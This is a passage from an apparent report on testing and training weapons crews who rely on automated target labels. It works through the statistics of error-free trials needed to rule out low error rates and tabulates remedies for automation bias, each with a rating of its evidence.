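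It takes a very long test to show that errors are rare. Suppose a crew accepts wrong labels with probability p. The chance that it catches every wrong label in n trials is (1 − p) to the power n. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence, n must be large enough that a crew with exactly that rate would get through without an error no more than 5 per cent of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

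| Error rate to rule out | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The number of error-free trials needed is roughly three divided by the error rate being tested for, so a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials. A single error in the test raises that to about 4,740. Each trial is a wrong label, and wrong labels must be rare enough that the crew does not come to expect them. If one label in 20 is wrong, the crew has to judge about 60,000 tracks to complete 3,000 trials, which would take 2,000 hours at two minutes each.

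An army could combine results from many crews, for example by showing 30 wrong labels to each of 100 crews, but this would measure only the average error rate. If 95 crews never accepted a wrong label and five accepted one in 50, the average would still be 1 in 1,000, and the test would probably not identify the five weak crews. Each crew experiences a first failure only once, so ruling out an error rate above 1 in 1,000 on first failures would take about 3,000 crews.

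Shorter tests can still expose serious problems. A crew that accepted 27 per cent of wrong labels, as the rested sonar operators did, would almost never get through 30 wrong labels without accepting one. Armies can therefore use tests of this length to find poorly prepared crews and compare training methods, but not to certify that a crew is safe around airliners.

### Distortions, remedies and evidence

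The ratings below refer to the effect on operators' decisions. Even the strongest evidence comes from small experiments with students.

| Distortion | Remedy | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Crews expect the automation to be right | Rare failures of every important kind in practice | Moderate: repeated laboratory experiments found better checking or fewer errors, but mostly for the kind of failure practised |
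| Crews misjudge how often the aid is wrong | Disclose its error rates and where the errors occur | Mixed: steadier or better-adjusted thresholds, but no better detection of mines |
| Crews expect too many attackers | Realistic or explained threat rates, with feedback | Moderate for the effect of threat rates on thresholds, weak for retraining crews |
| Operators miss rare threats | Artificial threats in live work | Moderate in visual search, poorly suited to loaded weapons |
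| Trainees depend on a marker | Practice without the marker, then with an imperfect one | Weak: mostly inference from learning theory |
| Trainees depend on instant answers | Delayed or less frequent feedback | Weak and mixed: from movement skills, with a risk of poorly set thresholds |
| Scores reward firing | Credit for correct holds, and debriefs on them | Moderate for the effect of payoffs on thresholds, untested as a remedy for missile crews |
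| Shooters fail to stop in time | Response-inhibition training | Limited: promising in simulated shooting, with doubtful relevance to a missile console |
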